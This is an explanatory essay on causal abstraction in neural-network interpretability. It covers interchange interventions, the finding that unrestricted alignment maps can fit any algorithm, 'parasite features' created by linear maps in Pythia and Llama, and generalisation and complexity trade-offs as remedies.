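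Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a small circuit that takes four bits, a, b, c and d. The circuit checks whether a = b and whether c = d, and answers "yes" if both checks have the same result. For 0, 0, 1, 1, both pairs match, so the answer is yes. For 0, 1, 0, 0, only the second pair matches, so the answer is no.

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, called the base, but replaces an intermediate value with the corresponding value from another input, called the source. If the base is 0, 0, 1, 1 and the source is 0, 1, 0, 0, replacing the result of the first check gives the algorithm "no match" for the first pair and "match" for the second, so its answer changes from yes to no. Researchers make the corresponding swap in the network and see whether its answer changes too. Interchange-intervention accuracy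 (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

Finding the corresponding value in the network is the hard part. Suppose a network computes p, which is 0 if a = b and 1 otherwise, and q, which does the same for c and d. It then stores only their sum, u = p + q, and their difference, v = p − q, and answers yes if v is 0. Neither u nor v corresponds to p. If all combinations of p and q are equally common in the base and the source, swapping either u or v gives the predicted answer half the time.

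But p = (u + v)/2 and q = (u − v)/2. If we translate the stored numbers into p and q, swap p and translate back, the network gives the predicted answer every time, so the IIA is 100%. This translation is an alignment map, and it has to be invertible because the network needs u and v to continue its computation.

Researchers usually find the alignment map with distributed alignment search, which freezes the network and trains the map by gradient descent until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. Like a probe, the map is a trained function attached to a frozen model, so it raises the same question of how much it may learn by itself.

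### A map for any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the alignment map, any algorithm fits any network that gives the same outputs. One of the four authors, Tiago Pimentel, was also the first author of the 2020 paper on the equality theorem. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
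- At every layer, different inputs lead to different internal states.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some internal state from which the rest of the network produces it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one spare coordinate in every layer.
- The network solves the task, so without any swap it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

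The second assumption is easier to meet than the one about single words, because a state here consists of all the vectors in a layer. The third can fail if there is a token that a language model's output layer can never make the most likely one, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

A layer with two coordinates, and inputs numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, can show how the proof works. The map translates the network's state for input k into the pair (k, k). The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable, and the second is a spare. Each coordinate identifies the input, so the first determines the variable's value.

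Swapping the first coordinate of input 7 into input 3 gives (7, 3), a pair that no input produces without a swap, so the network state it translates back into can be chosen. The pair identifies both the source and the base, so it determines the answer the algorithm predicts. By the third assumption, some state leads the network to that answer. Because the network is continuous, all states close enough to it do the same. There are uncountably many such states and only countably many pairs, so every pair can have its own state. The map therefore remains invertible, and every swap has the predicted effect. If the algorithm's variables are spread over several layers, the proof constructs a map for each layer in turn.

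A map built this way is a lookup table. For 1,000 inputs, it needs an entry for each of the 999,000 ordered pairs of different inputs, and filling in those entries requires running the algorithm. The table would pass the test even if the network computed nothing resembling the algorithm's variables.

Philosophers encountered a similar problem decades ago. Geiger and colleagues describe early accounts in which a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping turns the system's states into those of the computation. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to meet. David Chalmers responded by requiring the causal relations among the system's parts to match those of the computation as well, and Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to make this requirement precise. The 2025 theorem implies that even the causal requirement excludes very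 little unless the mapping is also restricted.

### How far the parallel with probes goes

Like the argument about unrestricted probes, the theorem relies on injectivity and shows that a suitable function exists, but not that training can find it. Both also imply that an unrestricted test can't distinguish between the cases researchers care about, whether two representations of the same text or two algorithms for the same task.

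An alignment map is more constrained than a probe. A probe outputs the label directly, while a map can only change the network's internal state, and the network's later layers must then produce the answer. If a network gave the same answer regardless of its internal state, a probe could still read labels from its vectors, but no map could change its answers. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) therefore shows at least that changes at the tested layer can control the output.

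The theorems also differ on untrained networks. The equality theorem applies to them unchanged, whereas the alignment theorem requires the network to solve the task. Without a swap, the map can't correct a network's wrong answers, because translating a state and then translating it back gives the original state. A network that gives wrong answers without a swap therefore won't match the algorithm in every case.

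But IIA counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs the map can set the state from which the network continues. A network could therefore fail the task completely and still have an IIA of 100%.

### Random networks that pass the test

Sutter and colleagues found such networks in experiments with three types of map. The identity map leaves the network's coordinates unchanged, so it can succeed only if each variable has its own neurons. The linear map multiplies the vector by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space. The nonlinear map is a RevNet, a neural network that is invertible by design and becomes more powerful with more layers or units.

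Their main task was hierarchical equality, which is the four-bit task with a vector of four numbers in place of each bit. They trained a perceptron with three layers of 16 units until it exceeded 99% accuracy on this task. Then they trained alignment maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 new swaps.

With linear maps, the algorithm that makes both equality checks fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones, which might suggest that the network holds the results of the two checks early on and has merged them by the third layer. This conclusion depends on the choice of map, because with a ten-layer RevNet the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers.

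The researchers also tested networks with random weights. In the first layer, the most powerful map, a RevNet, reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, against about 50% for guessing. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually reached higher IIA. The random network probably preserved enough of the input for the RevNet to learn the comparison itself, as a powerful probe might. The RevNet can't have memorized the test inputs, because they were new random vectors.

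Not every algorithm fitted in practice. One algorithm copies the first of the four vectors into its only intermediate variable and does the rest in a single step, and its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. The RevNet probably lacked the capacity for such a complicated map. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it exceeded 99% on those same swaps, but with 1.28 million it did not get above 55% even on the training data. Lost information does not explain the failure, since the researchers found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs. The claim that any algorithm can be fitted therefore holds for maps that exist in principle, but the researchers could not train one that fitted this algorithm.

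The other main experiment used language models from the Pythia suite, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The task, indirect object identification, is to continue texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. If we swap in the value from a text where the giver is named first, the algorithm predicts "Kristi" instead.

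Only the two larger models learned this task, but RevNets could align the algorithm with all four. The IIA reached 100% on randomly initialised copies of every size. The trained versions of the two smallest models aligned less well than their random copies. The researchers repeated the experiment with five other training runs of the largest model and found perfect alignments in most cases. They found none in one run, which they attribute to poor training of the map.

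The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. The IIA during its training depended on the map:

| Map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Mostly nearly perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

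Simpler maps were thus enough for near-perfect IIA as the model learned. The linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy most closely, which suggests that the model came to encode the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. But the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even this map may have learned part of the task.

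The non-linear representation dilemma is that linear maps may miss variables a network encodes non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can fit almost anything. There is no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

The best evidence for linear maps comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues used a task that two algorithms can solve, because "(A and B) or (B and C)" is equivalent to "B and (A or C)". They trained one network to follow the first formula and another to follow the second. In the layer where the first network held its intermediate values, linear maps gave perfect interchange intervention accuracy for the right algorithm and about 75% for the wrong one. For the second network, the wrong algorithm got about 65%. When RevNets replaced the linear maps, both algorithms fitted both networks almost perfectly.

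This case favoured linear maps because the training method had assigned each intermediate value to fixed neurons, which ordinary training does not do. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that recurrent networks store sequences in a fundamentally nonlinear form, and a linear map could miss variables stored this way. Other supposed counterexamples are less of a problem. For instance, language models place the days of the week on a circle, but a linear map can still isolate the plane that contains the circle.

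A more serious difficulty is that linear maps can also fit an algorithm that the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, illustrate this with the false rule that English uses "is" after masculine subjects and "are" after feminine ones. They imagine giving a language model an extra neuron whose value is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's behaviour.

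A linear map can nevertheless make the model appear to follow the false rule. Let g be the value of the new neuron, and let n be a coordinate that makes the model prefer "are" when it is positive and "is" when it is negative. Suppose that n is −1 for both "the man" and "the woman", since both are singular. Now let the map replace n with m = n − 2g and keep g as it is. This is linear, and n = m + 2g reverses it. The values are:

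| Subject | g | n | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| the man | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| the woman | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| the man, with g from "the woman" | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| the woman, with g from "the man" | −1 | −5 | −3 |

In the third row, n has become positive, so the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the man". In the last row, n is still negative, so "is" remains more probable. Both swaps between a man and a woman therefore match the false rule, even though the model never uses g. The link between gender and number exists only in the map. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

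An invertible linear map can provably create a link between a feature and the output whenever one direction separates the inputs by that feature, another direction controls the output, and the inputs in each class lie close enough together along the first direction. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

A rotation followed by an invertible linear map of two coordinates also revealed parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1b, this combination made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

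The other case is more worrying because a researcher could easily have believed the result. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a 2025 benchmark suggested that it might store a variable for carrying the one. If it does, then swapping the carry of 1 in 27 + 64 for the carry of 0 from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect, but the slightly more flexible map could.

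To check whether the model needed this variable, the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map had found. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The ones digits add up to ten or more in 45 of the 100 possible combinations, so a model without any information about the carry would get many more sums wrong. The small drop doesn't fully prove that the model didn't need the variable, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. But the researchers could also link the carry to changes in the answer other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would require.

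For both parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. For real subject-verb number agreement, by contrast, the singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Plotting these regions may therefore help researchers recognise a parasite feature.

The definition of a parasite feature is less clear. It requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues admit that they use "causally independent" informally. Gender and verb number are clearly independent in English grammar. But a carry and the tens digit are related in any correct method of addition, so the argument there depends on the removal experiment and the geometry. In an earlier dispute over similar illusions, Makelov and colleagues objected to swaps that exploit directions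 with no effect on the output, and Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions is not wrong in itself.

### Testing on new inputs

Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. A lookup table like the one in the proof would fail this test because it has no useful entries for new inputs.

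In the main Pythia experiment, the test texts were new but could contain names from the training texts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues repeated it on the largest model with no names shared between the training and test texts. They could no longer find a working map for the random network, even with a RevNet. On the trained model, the RevNet still reached 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well. The perfect result on the random network therefore depended on familiar names, much as probes on random word vectors depend on familiar words.

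With new names, even a RevNet distinguished the trained model from the random one, which is a better result for powerful maps than the theorem might suggest. But how much a generalisation test shows depends on what is new in it. On hierarchical equality, every test vector was new, and the random network still got over 80%, probably because the RevNet had learned a general rule for comparing vectors. The parasite features also worked on held-out test data. A map can generalise because it has learned its own rule or because it links two directions present in every input.

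### Accuracy against the complexity of the map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend that researchers who have no reason to expect linear encoding examine the trade-off between IIA and the complexity of the map. They point out that this revives the debate about probes, which ended without an agreed solution. Some methods from that debate carry over directly. For example, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction in 2024.

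The results for the largest Pythia model show why a single map is not enough. An eight-layer RevNet gives nearly the same IIA before and after training, so using it alone would suggest that training made no difference. A linear map shows a large difference but might miss a nonlinearly encoded variable. Reporting IIA for several maps, on both the trained model and an untrained copy, would show how much training simplified the required map.

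As with probes, complexity can be measured in more than one way. In the hierarchical equality experiments, IIA rose both with the size of the RevNet and with the number of coordinates that each swap replaced. In the Pythia experiments, every swap replaced half of the coordinates, so the map had many to use. Two studies could use the same RevNet and get different curves if their swaps replaced different numbers of coordinates.

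A preference for simple maps would not have exposed the carry variable in Llama as false either, because the map used to find it was only a rotation with an extra two-by-two matrix, far simpler than any of the RevNets.
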